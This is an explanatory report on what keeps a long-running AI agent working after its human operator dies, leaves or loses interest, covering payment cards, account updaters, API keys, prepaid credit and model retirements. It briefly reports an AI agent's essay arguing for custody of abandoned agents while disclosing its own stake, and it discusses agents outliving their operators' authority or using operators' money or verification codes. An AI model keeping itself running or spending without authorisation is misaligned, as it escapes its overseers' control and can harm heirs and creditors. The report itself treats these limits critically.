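# What stops working when an AI agent's human operator disappears

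## What an agent runs on, and the ways an operator can disappear

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions over many steps, such as answering email, running code or posting on a social network. Unlike a chat assistant, which does nothing until its user types, a long-running agent starts on a schedule or when a message comes in. It reads what is new, acts and waits again, and it can do this for months. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes such an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running even after the person who gave it has moved on.

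The operator, also called the owner, sponsor or principal, is the person or organisation that set the agent running and whose name, money and accounts it uses. Nearly everything the agent needs, such as a server billed monthly, a model billed by use or a domain name registered yearly, comes from companies that supply it to a customer on agreed terms. Each of these is a dependency, meaning something the agent needs that someone else can cut off. When the operator dies, loses interest or goes out of business, the dependencies rarely all end on the same day. How long the agent lasts depends on which one fails first and whether anyone, including the agent, can maintain or replace it.

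### The parts of a long-running agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in early 2026 that set up six agents and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels, files, tools and a scheduler. The program ran day and night on a virtual machine at the hosting company Fly.io, with its own 20 gigabytes of disk.

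The model is separate from this program. OpenClaw sends text to a model and receives text back, usually over a paid interface (an API) that identifies the customer by a secret string, the API key. Four of the six agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Neither model retains anything between calls, so the information an agent needs to carry over is kept in ordinary text files on the machine: its instructions, a description of its personality, a long-term memory and a log for each day. The program sends several of these files to the model at every turn. It also calls the model with a checklist every 30 minutes by default, and it can start particular tasks at set times. The agents had accounts on the chat service Discord and mailboxes at ProtonMail for communicating with the outside world.

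Agents on open social networks look much the same. longform.social's *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (2026) lists a social account, a written description of who the agent is, and memory that the agent can read and write.

Of these parts, only the text files belong to the agent in any practical sense, and even they usually sit on a disk the operator rents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts today's ordinary agents at the lowest of four levels of independence, where a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. Such an agent stops when anyone shuts down its process or revokes its credentials.

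According to *ASTELD* (2026), OpenClaw keeps its API keys and login tokens as plain text in the same home directory as its memory files. Anyone who has the machine therefore has the credentials, and an operator whose server disappears can lose the program, memory and keys together. Losing the model account does less damage, because the agent stops running but its files survive. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a layer above the model, which can run locally through a program called Ollama, so an operator can also avoid the model bill. The agent then depends on a computer, an electricity supply and an internet connection instead of an account with a model company, but these are normally in the operator's name too.

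### Four parties to one account

An operator's account involves four roles, which different people can fill. The account holder is the party the provider recognises as its customer. The payer is the party whose card or bank account is charged. The credential holder has the key, token or password that lets software act on the account. The owner of the recovery channel controls the email address, phone number or device that the provider uses to restore access.

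In an invented example, a translation company has an agent that answers customer enquiries. The company signed up with the model provider, so it is the account holder. The founder entered her own credit card in the first month and nobody changed it, so she is the payer. A freelance developer created the API key, pasted it into a file on the server and kept a copy. Password resets go to the work email address of an office manager who left last year.

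If the founder dies, the company still exists and the key still works, but the first charge after her bank closes the card will fail. The freelancer can keep using the model until then but can't enter a new card. Somebody could get in to fix the bill only through the office manager's mailbox, which nobody reads.

Providers build their systems to allow this kind of split. Anthropic's *Admin API* documentation describes one role that manages API keys and another that manages billing. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, points out that static API keys do not prove identity and that any person or service with the key can call the interface. It also says that people commonly give agents their own personal or company logins. Whether an agent uses an API key or a person's login matters once somebody leaves.

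### How operators disappear

An operator supplies money and reads the provider's notices, both without much thought. The ways an operator can disappear differ mainly in which of these stops first.

A hosting company doesn't automatically learn that an operator has died. It can keep charging the card on file until the card expires, the account behind it runs out of money, or somebody tells the bank. Meanwhile, warnings pile up in a mailbox that nobody opens. Relatives or an executor may have a legal claim to the accounts but not know that the agent exists.

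If the operator is incapacitated, say by a stroke, the provider sees the same thing as after a death: payments go through and notices go unanswered. But there is no estate or executor, so a relative can act only with legal authority that the operator granted earlier or a court grants now. The operator may also recover and regain access to everything their passwords still open.

An operator who loses interest is still alive, reachable by phone and receiving notices. Money is the likely weak point, because people check their card statements and cancel what they no longer want. The operator can still pass an identity check (the provider's verification that a real person or company is behind the account) if someone persuades them to do it.

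When an employee leaves, the company usually still holds and pays for the account, but notices stop reaching the right person. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes an imaginary scheduled job six months after an agent set it up. The person who asked for it has since changed teams. The job calls a service with a key that someone replaced in April, its bounced mail returns to an address nobody reads, and its costs are charged to a budget nobody reviews. Because the old key no longer works, the job still runs but achieves nothing, a difference that is easy to miss.

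Companies can have a procedure for departures. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, distinguishes revoking an agent's access from permanently removing its identity, and recommends that companies follow a structured process for permanent removal. But on consumer services, the user starts the removal, so nobody starts it if the user has died.

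Only when a company is wound up does the operator's disappearance bring in someone with a duty to review the bills. A liquidator takes control of the company's money and contracts, and has good reason to stop payments that don't benefit the creditors. The liquidator may receive notices and can renew a service, but will seldom want to. Once the company is dissolved, the account holder no longer exists, even if a former employee still has a working key. A business that stops trading without any formal process is more like an individual who has lost interest. So is an online collective whose members stop voting, a case that Hu and Fangting (2026) discuss alongside death and lost keys in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*.

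### Expired, flagged, unrecoverable

A dependency lapses when it ends because nobody paid, renewed, signed in or answered a notice. Three outcomes are worth tracking separately because they have different remedies.

A dependency has expired when its term or paid period has run out. Many providers allow a grace period before the service or data is lost, and a late payment during that time fully resolves the problem. A dependency is flagged when the provider has restricted the account because of a missed payment, an unanswered check or unusual activity. This can happen even when every bill is paid, and money alone may not lift the restriction if the provider asks for a passport. A dependency is unrecoverable when the provider will no longer restore the account, name or data to anyone, regardless of payment or proof.

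The three do not always happen in that order. A key with no end date never expires, but its account can still be flagged, and deleted data can be unrecoverable while the account that held it is still open. A deliberate shutdown is a separate case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives agents four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) to distinguish revoking an agent from deleting it. This scheme assumes that an owner is there to move the agent from one state to the next.

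What an agent can do about a lapse depends on whether it needs to maintain a dependency or replace one. Maintaining a dependency means keeping an existing one working with access the agent already has, for example by opening a renewal notice in its own mailbox and confirming it. Replacing one means obtaining an equivalent without the operator after the old one has gone. The trial by Shapira and colleagues shows the difference. The agents needed a good deal of human help to open their own ProtonMail accounts, which the researchers had encouraged them to do. Once the mailboxes existed, the agents replied to routine messages on their own and passed the doubtful ones to their humans.

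An agent with access to the systems it runs on also may not maintain them. The agents could have written themselves a list of things to check at every wake-up, but they rarely or never did so without explicit instructions. They tended to ask their operators what to do next. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until a human noticed and restarted them. The authors attribute part of this to software faults, and later versions and models may do better. Still, an agent that can renew a domain but hasn't been told to check the renewal date will probably let the domain expire.

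### A record for each dependency

Anyone judging a particular agent needs a separate record for each dependency: the server, the model account, and each domain, mailbox and phone number. The entries on the right describe the translation company's model account while the founder is alive.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The provider's customer, and where the credential sits | The company; key in a file on the server, copy with the freelancer |
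| Payer | Whose card, account or balance, and when it runs out | The founder's own card, valid to March 2028 |
| Recovery channel | Where password resets go, and who reads them today | Former office manager's address; nobody |
| Next renewal | The next date on which someone must pay, renew or confirm | First of the month |
| Grace period | Time from a missed date to loss of service, then to loss of data | Unknown; check the provider's terms |
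| Who can restore it | People whom the provider would accept, and with what proof | A director, with company documents |
| Agent's own options | Maintain, replace, both or neither | Neither: no access to the billing page, no card |

An entry of "unknown" is better than a guess. Comparing the finished records is also useful because a single failure can disable dependencies that looked separate. For example, one card often pays for several services, and a mailbox on the operator's own domain stops receiving password resets if the domain is lost.

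Three existing proposals for agent registers would make an operator's disappearance more orderly, but none of the fields they describe shows whose payment card is about to be declined. The registration record in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* has fields for owner, operator, issuer, permitted tools and memory stores, which show what the agent may do. *Who Can Say No?* calls for a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on organisations to decide whether credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when an agent outlives the session that authorised it.

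### Two opposed claims

People who write about abandoned agents give two contradictory answers to the question of what happens next.

astral100 is an AI agent with an account on the AT Protocol, the open system beneath the social network Bluesky. Its essay argues that when the operator walks away "the agent just stops". Its reasoning is that the company supplying the computing deals only with a human customer, so when that customer's payments lapse, the running process ends, along with everything that depended on it. The essay also proposes a form of custody for such agents. In *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a comment to NIST, the same account appears as an autonomous research agent and puts the number of agents on the network at more than 40. Another of these agents writes in *What Protocols Assume About Existence* that if its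 operator stopped running the scheduler, its stored memories would survive but it would stop acting.

This is thin evidence. The essay's only case is an agent called Cassi, whose operator deliberately shut her down over security concerns and kept the memory files. The operator had not disappeared, and no bills had gone unpaid. The essay also discloses that its author would benefit from the custody it recommends. A later piece by astral100, *The Account Just Stops Posting*, lists "orphaning" separately from the sudden pull, which suggests that the plain version of the claim was too simple.

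The second claim is common in identity-security writing. In *The Ghost Agent Problem*, Engle argues that when an employee leaves and IT closes their account, the agents they built keep running because the agents log in with their own credentials, which nobody revokes. Engle's company sells a product that ties agents' credentials to their owners' employment, and his cases are imagined or openly hypothetical.

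The mechanism has better support than the anecdotes. Anthropic's *Administration API* documentation says that API keys persist because they belong to the organisation, not to individual users. *API key scope (Tenant vs User)*, an administrators' guide to one business product, says that after a user is deleted, keys that cover the whole organisation continue to work, while calls with keys scoped to that user fail. NHI Mgmt Group traces a breach at the retailer Coupang, which exposed 33.7 million records, to a signing key that stayed valid after an employee left, though that key did not belong to an agent.

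Surveys establish less than their headlines imply. In a January 2026 poll of 418 IT and security professionals, only 21 per cent reported a formal process for decommissioning agents, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* notes that a security vendor commissioned the poll. The 21 per cent figure doesn't show how many agents kept running after someone left. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. An agent that works through an employee's personal login may well stop, rather than keep running unattended, when IT closes that login.

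The first claim concerns an individual whose payments stop, and the second a company that keeps paying after one person has left. Neither covers an operator who dies but whose card remains valid for two years, and both assume that the money is the operator's. Hu and Fangting drop that assumption in a work of speculative design about agents that exist on a blockchain and earn into a wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its private key. Such an agent freezes only when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by adding funds. Qu and colleagues are more cautious about agents with their own money. They argue that if an agent depends on one particular host or on an account that requires an identity, shutting down that host or account can disable the agent whatever its balance.

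## Payment cards and bank accounts

Most of an agent's suppliers automatically charge a card on file. Cloudflare warns customers in *Account and domain management best practices* that nearly all online services bill this way, and that a failed charge can disrupt the service if nobody resolves it in time. If one card pays for the server, the model and the domain, a block on it can stop all three within weeks of each other. How long an abandoned agent keeps running therefore depends heavily on how long the card works unattended.

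### How a recurring charge works

When the founder of the invented translation company entered her card, she also agreed to future charges that need no further action from her. Visa calls these merchant-initiated transactions, and the merchant makes them using card details it stored during an earlier payment by the customer. Visa's *Credentialed Transactions Developer Guide* separates recurring charges, such as a streaming subscription, from unscheduled ones, which fall at irregular times under the same standing permission. A monthly server bill is recurring, while automatic top-ups of a model account when its balance runs low fit the unscheduled type better.

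The stored details may be the card number or a network token, a substitute number that the card network issues and links to the real card. On the billing date, the charge then goes through four steps:

1. The provider sends an authorisation request to its own bank or processor (the acquirer), which forwards it through the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuer).
2. The issuer checks that the account is open, the card is valid, the money or credit is there and the charge does not look fraudulent.
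3. The issuer approves the charge, or declines it with a code that gives the reason.
4. After a decline, the provider's billing system usually emails the account holder and tries again over the following days or weeks.

The reason for a decline largely determines whether retrying will help. A charge that failed for lack of funds may succeed after the next salary payment, but a charge to a closed account will fail every time. An expired card needs new details, which the provider can sometimes get without asking the customer. Providers also differ in how many times they retry and what they switch off afterwards. Later sections cover these differences for each service.

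### Why an expired card may keep paying

Visa and Mastercard run account updaters, services that pass new card details from issuers to merchants. When an issuer replaces a card, it sends the new number and expiry date to the network. A merchant that has the old details can then ask for the current ones through its acquirer. Mastercard's *Automatic Billing Updater* also lets merchants subscribe to a stored card and receive changes as they happen, or query the service after a decline and retry the charge.

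The networks built these services to spare customers an interruption, and they spare an absent operator the same interruption. Visa (2016) advertised that its updater requires no action from the cardholder. Merchants also learn very little about the cardholder from the updater. According to Visa, it sends them changes of number and expiry date, notices of account closures and advice to contact the cardholder, but no changes of name or address.

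Whether the update arrives depends partly on the issuer. BECU's *Visa® Account Updater*, a page from an American credit union, says merchants receive the new expiry date once the cardholder activates the new card. If the operator is dead, nobody activates the card and merchants keep the old date. Visa, by contrast, says issuers submit the new details when they reissue a card, and does not mention activation. For a particular agent, it's worth checking the rule at the operator's bank.

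Replacements after loss, theft or fraud are less predictable. Visa's service supports number changes for lost and stolen cards, but BECU excludes them for security reasons. According to First National Bank Alaska's *How do I opt out of the Automatic Billing Updater service?*, merchants are told that a lost or stolen card is no longer valid. A data breach at an unrelated shop could therefore end an abandoned agent's payments years before the card's printed expiry date.

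Coverage has gaps too. Dollar Bank's *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater (ABU)* says that Mastercard requires the service for all consumer and business cards, but First National Bank Alaska warns that not every merchant takes part. Visa reports its highest participation in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy and Greece. Network tokens can close some of these gaps, because the merchant can keep using the same token after the network links it to the replacement card.

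If the translation company's founder died tomorrow and nobody told the bank, her card would probably keep paying for the agent until it expired in March 2028, provided the account had money. After that, payments would either fail at the next charge or continue on a replacement card, even though nobody had ever held it, until that card expired too.

According to Mastercard's *FAQ & Support*, the network may delete a merchant's subscription once a card has been expired for more than 13 months without an update from the issuer. A late update may still be possible before then, but it is unlikely to prevent much disruption because few suppliers will wait that long to be paid.

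### When the bank learns of a death or a dissolution

When a bank learns that a customer has died, it normally blocks their cards and freezes any account in their sole name, though it may still allow a few payments such as funeral costs. The next charge for the agent then fails, even if the account holds plenty of money. The bank may learn of the death from a relative, an executor or, in some countries, an official death register.

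Once an account has closed, the account updater becomes a disadvantage to the agent because it can tell merchants about the closure. Visa (2017) gave acquirers two business days to forward such responses. A provider that checks its stored cards before billing can therefore learn of the closure without attempting a charge.

A frozen account differs from an empty one in who can fix the problem. The money in a frozen account belongs to the operator's estate, so the agent can't use it, but someone with authority over the estate can choose to pay the agent's bills from it. If the account is joint, the surviving holder can usually keep using it, and a direct debit may continue unnoticed.

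How long an agent can keep making payments after its operator dies depends on when the bank learns of the death. A family that notifies the bank within two weeks stops the payments by then. If the operator had no close relatives and the bank never hears of the death, the agent can keep charging the card for years.

A liquidator normally stops a company's cards. A company can also disappear less visibly, for example when a registrar strikes it off for failing to file its accounts. In the United Kingdom, a dissolved company's remaining property, including its bank balance, passes to the Crown. The bank will freeze the account once it notices the dissolution, but that may take some time.

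None of this affects a card in somebody else's name. If the translation company dissolved while its founder was alive, her own card would still be charged for its model account until she noticed the charge on her statement and cancelled it.

### Inactivity, fraud checks and dormant balances

Issuers close cards that customers stop using. US rules allow an issuer to close a credit card account after three consecutive months with no new borrowing and no balance owed. An agent's main card is safe from this because every monthly charge counts as use, but a backup card is at risk if the operator added it to a billing page years ago and hasn't used it since.

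It is harder to predict when a fraud check will block a card, because that depends on what the agent does. An issuer may decline a charge that looks unusual and ask the cardholder to confirm it. Visa's listed decline codes include "refer to issuer", and merchants can also receive advice to contact the cardholder. If the operator has gone, nobody will see the request to confirm the charge, and the card may stay flagged even though it has funds and is years from expiring.

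If an agent buys the same server time every month, the card issuer has little reason to ask the operator to confirm the payment. The issuer is more likely to ask if the agent triples its spending on models or starts paying unfamiliar merchants abroad. An agent that uses the operator's card to replace lost services may therefore cause the issuer to block the card, which would cut off the services it still has.

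Banks must also keep their customer information up to date. Under a European Union regulation that applies from July 2027, they must update it at least once a year for higher-risk customers and every five years for everyone else. American rules set no fixed interval, and banks there are expected to update their records according to risk. Banks usually request the information by letter or through the banking app, and may restrict the account if they get no answer. The European intervals therefore put a rough outer limit on how long a missing operator's bank account there stays in normal use, whatever its balance.

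Later still, after three to five years without contact from the owner, American states usually require banks to hand a dormant account over to the state. In the United Kingdom, banks can pass the money to a central reclaim fund after 15 years without customer activity. The owner or their heirs can still claim the money in either country, so it is not unrecoverable in the sense used here, although the agent has lost access to it.

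A running agent spends money every month, so most agents will probably empty an unattended account before it becomes dormant. The model law that some American states have adopted also counts an automatic withdrawal as a sign of the owner's interest if the owner authorised it earlier. In those states, automatic payments for the agent's bills can keep the account from becoming dormant.

### Other ways of paying

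An operator can also pay by prepaid card, virtual card, direct debit or delegated mandate, which is a signed permission for an agent to spend within limits.

| Method | What it draws on | What ends it if nobody attends to it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | A credit line or bank account | A block, lack of funds, or expiry without an update |
| Prepaid card | Money loaded in advance | An empty balance, or the card's expiry |
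| Direct debit | A bank account | A freeze, closure or lack of funds |
| Virtual card | Another card or account | Its own limit or end date, or failure of the account behind it |
| Delegated mandate | The operator's card or account | Its expiry, budget or permitted number of uses, or failure of the card |

The date when a prepaid card will stop paying is the easiest to calculate. If the card holds $600 and the agent costs $50 a month, it will last twelve months, provided it doesn't expire first and the issuer charges no fees. A bank that freezes the dead operator's current account may not know the card exists.

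A direct debit can last longest, because there is no card to expire. Under the European SEPA scheme, the permission lapses after 36 months without a collection, so monthly collections keep it active. Payments continue until the account runs out of money, the bank restricts it or somebody cancels the instruction.

### Does a delegated mandate expire?

Card networks and technology companies are building payment systems for AI agents. Their documents generally put a time limit on an agent's authority to spend, and they leave the cost with the person who granted it.

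Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, and its standards work has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. AP2 uses signed mandates. For a purchase made while the user is away, the user approves an open mandate with constraints, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase that meets those constraints. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving the open mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. The example mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour.

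That advice is not a requirement, since AP2's *Payment Mandate* marks the expiry field as optional. The protocol also allows repeat payments, which can be daily, monthly or yearly, with optional limits on the number of payments and the total budget. In theory, an operator could approve a monthly payment with no end date, and it would continue for as long as the card worked. The format for purchases is stricter, because its rule for listing items does not let one open mandate cover several checkouts.

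Mastercard supports a different format, Verifiable Intent, and has said it will build it into its Agent Pay service. According to Legal Context Protocol, a related project that summarises the format, the credential tying the consumer to a card lasts about a year, the consumer's permission for an agent to act alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signed record of a purchase lasts about five minutes. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a copy of the project's own description, also gives the five-minute figure. If providers keep to those lifetimes, an agent paying this way would lose its authority within about a month of its operator's last approval, even if the card is valid for years longer.

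Visa's version also depends on the consumer's existing card. Visa issues a token for an eligible credit, debit or prepaid card, and the consumer sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to their device. If that set-up fails, the agent normally cannot create a purchase instruction. Visa's purchase requests include fields for a spending threshold and an end time. According to *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* by Basis Theory, which resells access to the system, each instruction must also refer to an active card enrolment.

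Stripe, a payment processor, offers a shared payment token that refers to the buyer's payment method and has a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* says that the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total and can revoke the token at any time. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* expires after 24 hours. Lago, which makes billing software, warns that a charge fails once the token has expired or run out, and that the business must attach a new one to keep collecting payments.

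These lifetimes come from specifications and sample code, and operators may choose different ones in practice. Long-running permissions also have obvious commercial appeal. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that EMVCo, the body that maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared service for tracking consumers' instructions across repeat purchases and cumulative spending limits.

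An agent may not need a mandate to make payments. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that an agent can check out today using a standing authorisation that its user approved weeks earlier. Similarly, an agent logged in to a cloud account with a stored card can keep spending until the login or the card fails, regardless of any mandate's expiry date.

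### What the operator's logins allow

An agent with access to the operator's billing pages and online banking can check the card's expiry date, notice a failed charge and switch a supplier to a second card already on file. It can also cut its costs to make a balance last, or buy credit in advance if the supplier allows it, so that a later card failure doesn't stop the service immediately. It may be able to move money between the operator's accounts, though banks often ask for extra confirmation.

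An agent needs permission to use its operator's money, and having the login does not give it that permission. After the operator dies, the money belongs to the estate, so an agent that moves it to a prepaid balance may be spending money owed to heirs or creditors. An operator who wants the agent to continue would have to arrange that beforehand.

Unlike routine maintenance, a bank's check on the cardholder may require the operator. Visa's list of extra checks for enrolling a card includes codes sent by text or email, approval in the bank's app and a telephone call. An agent that reads the operator's mailbox could copy out an emailed code, but it doesn't have the operator's phone, fingerprint or passport, and it can't appear as the operator in a live video. AP2 explicitly forbids a language model from handling the exchange in which a user approves a mandate. The approval screen must run on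 deterministic code.

When a bank asks for a code, it is checking that its customer made or approved the payment. If the customer did neither, an agent that entered the code would be impersonating them, even if it were able to pass the check. If the operator has died, the bank would freeze the account once told. An operator who has only lost interest can still answer, so the agent's best option is to forward the bank's message and ask whether they approve the payment.

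## API keys and paid access to models

The founder's card pays for the translation company's model account, but the agent never handles the card. Each time the agent needs the model, its program sends a request with the API key. The provider looks up the key, checks that the account has credit, runs the model and deducts the cost. The request fails if the key is invalid, the credit has run out, or the provider has withdrawn the requested model. These problems can arise years apart, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

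### Why a key can outlast the person who made it

Many API keys don't expire unless somebody sets an end date. What happens to a key when its creator leaves depends on what the provider attaches it to.

OpenAI's personal keys stop working when an administrator removes their owner from the organisation or project. Its keys for service accounts, which are identities for software, keep working, as do Anthropic's organisation-owned keys. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, every Gemini key belongs to a project, which also holds the billing settings and permissions. Newer Google keys act through a service account within that project.

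Even a personal key stops working only when somebody removes its user. If the founder dies and nobody tells the administrator, or if she was the administrator, her key keeps working.

Google API keys can keep working for years. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 working keys that had gained access to Gemini without their owners' knowledge. Developers had created many of them years earlier for services such as maps.

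An old key is also easier to steal and misuse when nobody is watching the bill. Truffle Security cites a developer on Reddit who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft. A thief could use up an absent operator's credit with the model provider or push the operator's card to its limit. Google says it can quickly block newer keys that it detects in public, which would also stop an agent that had posted its own key by mistake.

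### Tokens that end through age or disuse

Other services issue short-lived access tokens, which often last about an hour. When one expires, the agent's program gets another, usually with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. This needs no human, so the hourly expiry doesn't limit the agent. The date to record is when the refresh token will fail.

Google's refresh tokens, which an agent might use to read Gmail, stop working after six months without use. They can also expire after seven days if the developer left the app in Google's "testing" mode, an easy mistake in a hobby project. Changing the account's password also revokes any tokens that give access to Gmail, so a relative who resets a dead operator's password to look for bills may unknowingly cut off the agent's access to email.

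An agent that writes software also needs access to a code host such as GitHub, often through a personal access token. GitHub deletes these tokens after a year without use. Its newer, fine-grained tokens can also have a fixed end date, and organisations cap their life at 366 days by default. An agent that uploads code every day keeps its token from being deleted for disuse, but still loses access if the token reaches a fixed end date. Someone must then log in to the website and create a new one.

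A GitHub deploy key gives access to a single repository and does not depend on the user who added it. For an agent that works on one project, a deploy key is likely to outlast a personal token.

### How long prepaid credit lasts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models as prepaid credit, so if the operator's card is declined, the agent can keep using the models until the credit runs out. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* says that credit expires one year after purchase, or after 180 days if the customer bought it in Japan after 13 November 2026. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* and Google's *Billing* also give a limit of one year. A single purchase of any size therefore can't keep an agent running for more than a year.

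Automatic top-up keeps credit from running out as long as the operator's card works. The operator sets a low balance that triggers a purchase and a higher balance that the purchase restores. If the purchase fails, OpenAI emails the operator and keeps serving requests until the credit runs out.

The balance that triggers an automatic reload and the balance the reload restores determine how long the agent lasts after the card fails. If no credit expires first, the minimum time in months is the trigger balance divided by the agent's monthly cost, and the maximum is the restored balance divided by that cost. An agent that costs $50 a month, with a trigger of $10 and a restored balance of $60, would last between 6 and 36 days. Raising the trigger to $100 would guarantee at least two months.

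The monthly cost can change even if the agent behaves as before. OpenClaw's default check every 30 minutes makes 1,440 calls in a 30-day month. If each call sends 10,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), the checks alone use 14.4 million tokens. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists an introductory input price of $2 per million tokens for the model Gemini 4 Carbon, rising to $4 after 30 November 2026. Ignoring replies and discounts, the checks would cost $28.80 a month before the change and $57.60 after it. A balance of $300 would last about five months at the higher price instead of ten.

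People settling the operator's affairs can also affect the balance. If they dispute a past payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit. If they cancel a prepaid plan, OpenAI turns off top-ups but lets the customer use the remaining credit. An heir can't move that credit to their own account because OpenAI makes it non-transferable.

Customers' accounts differ on whether providers warn them before prepaid credits expire. A 2025 post by maytc, *Tell HN*, quoted an email from Anthropic that warned of an approaching expiry date and recommended automatic top-up. *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification* reports no warning from OpenAI, whose support staff said that customers must monitor their own balance. An agent that can see the billing page should record the date of each purchase in its memory files.

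| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of billing guide | Undated; includes a rule for purchases after 13 November 2026 | Undated | August 2026 |
| Life of credit | One year; 180 days for newer purchases in Japan | One year | One year |
| If top-up fails | Email to customer; calls stop when credit runs out | Calls stop when credit runs out | Every key on the billing account stops when credit runs out |
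| Unused keys | Unknown | Unknown | Google has blocked long-unused keys without restrictions since 7 May 2026 |
| If the key's creator leaves | Personal key stops on removal; service-account key continues | Key continues | Key continues with its project |
| Identity check | Required for some models | Unknown | Unknown |

### Requests that need an answer from the account holder

An agent can lose access to a model even while its operator's card is valid, if the provider asks the operator to do something and nobody responds. In August 2026 Google was moving Gemini customers from monthly bills to prepaid credit. Each customer had to select the new plan and buy at least $10 of credit before a date given in their account notice, or risk an interruption.

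Google also stopped accepting unrestricted standard keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. These older keys identify a project but not the caller, and could work with any service that the project had enabled. Somebody with access to the project could restrict the key or create a new one in minutes, but the agent would stay offline until they did.

Google said in its guide that Gemini would reject all remaining standard keys in September 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that this notice disappeared on 26 September. Google may have postponed the change or dropped it, so it is safer to replace a standard key while the operator is still around.

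A replacement key may not work in older software. In *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user suspects that older versions of OpenClaw reject valid new keys because they expect the old format. This is only a guess, but testing the new key before deleting the old one is easy.

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in 2025. A representative must show a government-issued identity document to unlock certain models and features, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An agent may run for years on an older model without this check, then need it to switch to the model's successor.

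Some interruptions are outside the customer's control. *Manual billing sync request* (2026) describes a Google project that showed an active paid account but had received "credits are depleted" errors for more than two weeks. The customer asked Google's staff to correct the billing record. If the operator is missing, somebody else has to notice the fault and persuade the provider to investigate.

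### When the provider withdraws the model

Providers regularly retire older models. A request that names a retired model may fail even if the key still works and the account has credit. On 18 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June, which gave customers 103 days to change their settings. A later reply in *AQ. auth key returns ACCESS_TOKEN_TYPE_UNSUPPORTED via raw curl* says the model is no longer available, so an agent that still named it would have stopped working.

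Providers vary widely in how much notice they give before shutting down a model. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google gave 11 days before it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, but it redirected requests to the next version, so an agent that used the old model name could continue.

Google typically returns an error when a request names a retired model on its Vertex AI cloud platform. Redirecting the request to another model disrupts an unattended agent less, but still carries risks. In November 2026, Google gave 29 days' notice that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the newer model's price. It also warned that the new model handled some settings differently and no longer accepted others. A request from an old agent program could reach the new model and still fail.

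The lack of a retirement date is also little assurance that a model will stay available. Tech Dev Notes records that Google removed the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro in early August. On 22 September the documentation described the model as available only to customers who had already been using it. Google was due to start redirecting requests for the model ten weeks later. An agent that lost its account in the meantime couldn't have opened a new one and continued with the same model, because new customers had no access to it.

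Operators can use a general model name such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google moves to newer models over time. The agent is then less likely to stop when a model is retired, but its behaviour may change without anyone having tested the new model.

### What the agent can fix

An agent that can edit its own settings can switch to a newer model, but only before the old one stops working. Once calls to the model fail, the agent can't read the error message or decide what to do, because it relies on the model for both. The same happens when the credit runs out or the provider blocks the key.

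The simplest protection is for the operator to set up a fallback model from a different company in advance. The agent program can then switch to it automatically when the main model fails, and the agent can investigate the failure. The fallback needs its own key and credit, and that credit will also expire after a year, even if unused.

With only its key and access to its own machine, an agent can switch to another model that the key allows and make its credit last longer. In the earlier example, checking for work once an hour instead of every 30 minutes would halve the cost of the checks. The agent can't add money or unblock its key.

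An agent that can log in to the provider's website may be able to do more than one with only an API key, depending on the account's role. Anthropic requires an Admin or Billing role to buy credit or change the card. Google requires permissions such as those of a Project Editor to create a key. With suitable access and the operator's permission to spend, an agent could buy credit with a stored card or replace a key before a deadline.

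An agent with access to Google's billing settings can return to the free tier by disconnecting its project from the billing account. The free tier has lower limits and fewer models. According to Releasebot, Google added Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model for everyday coding and agent work, to the free tier in November 2026. Google may use free-tier prompts to improve its products, so the free tier would be a poor choice for the translation company, whose agent handles customers' enquiries.

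The account holder has to complete any identity check and will usually have to supply a new card. An agent can draft a message to the provider's support staff about a restricted account, but it can't truthfully claim to be the customer. At the translation company, a director could take over the account. If the account belonged to the founder personally, the provider would have to decide whether to deal with her executor.

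### Running an open-weight model instead

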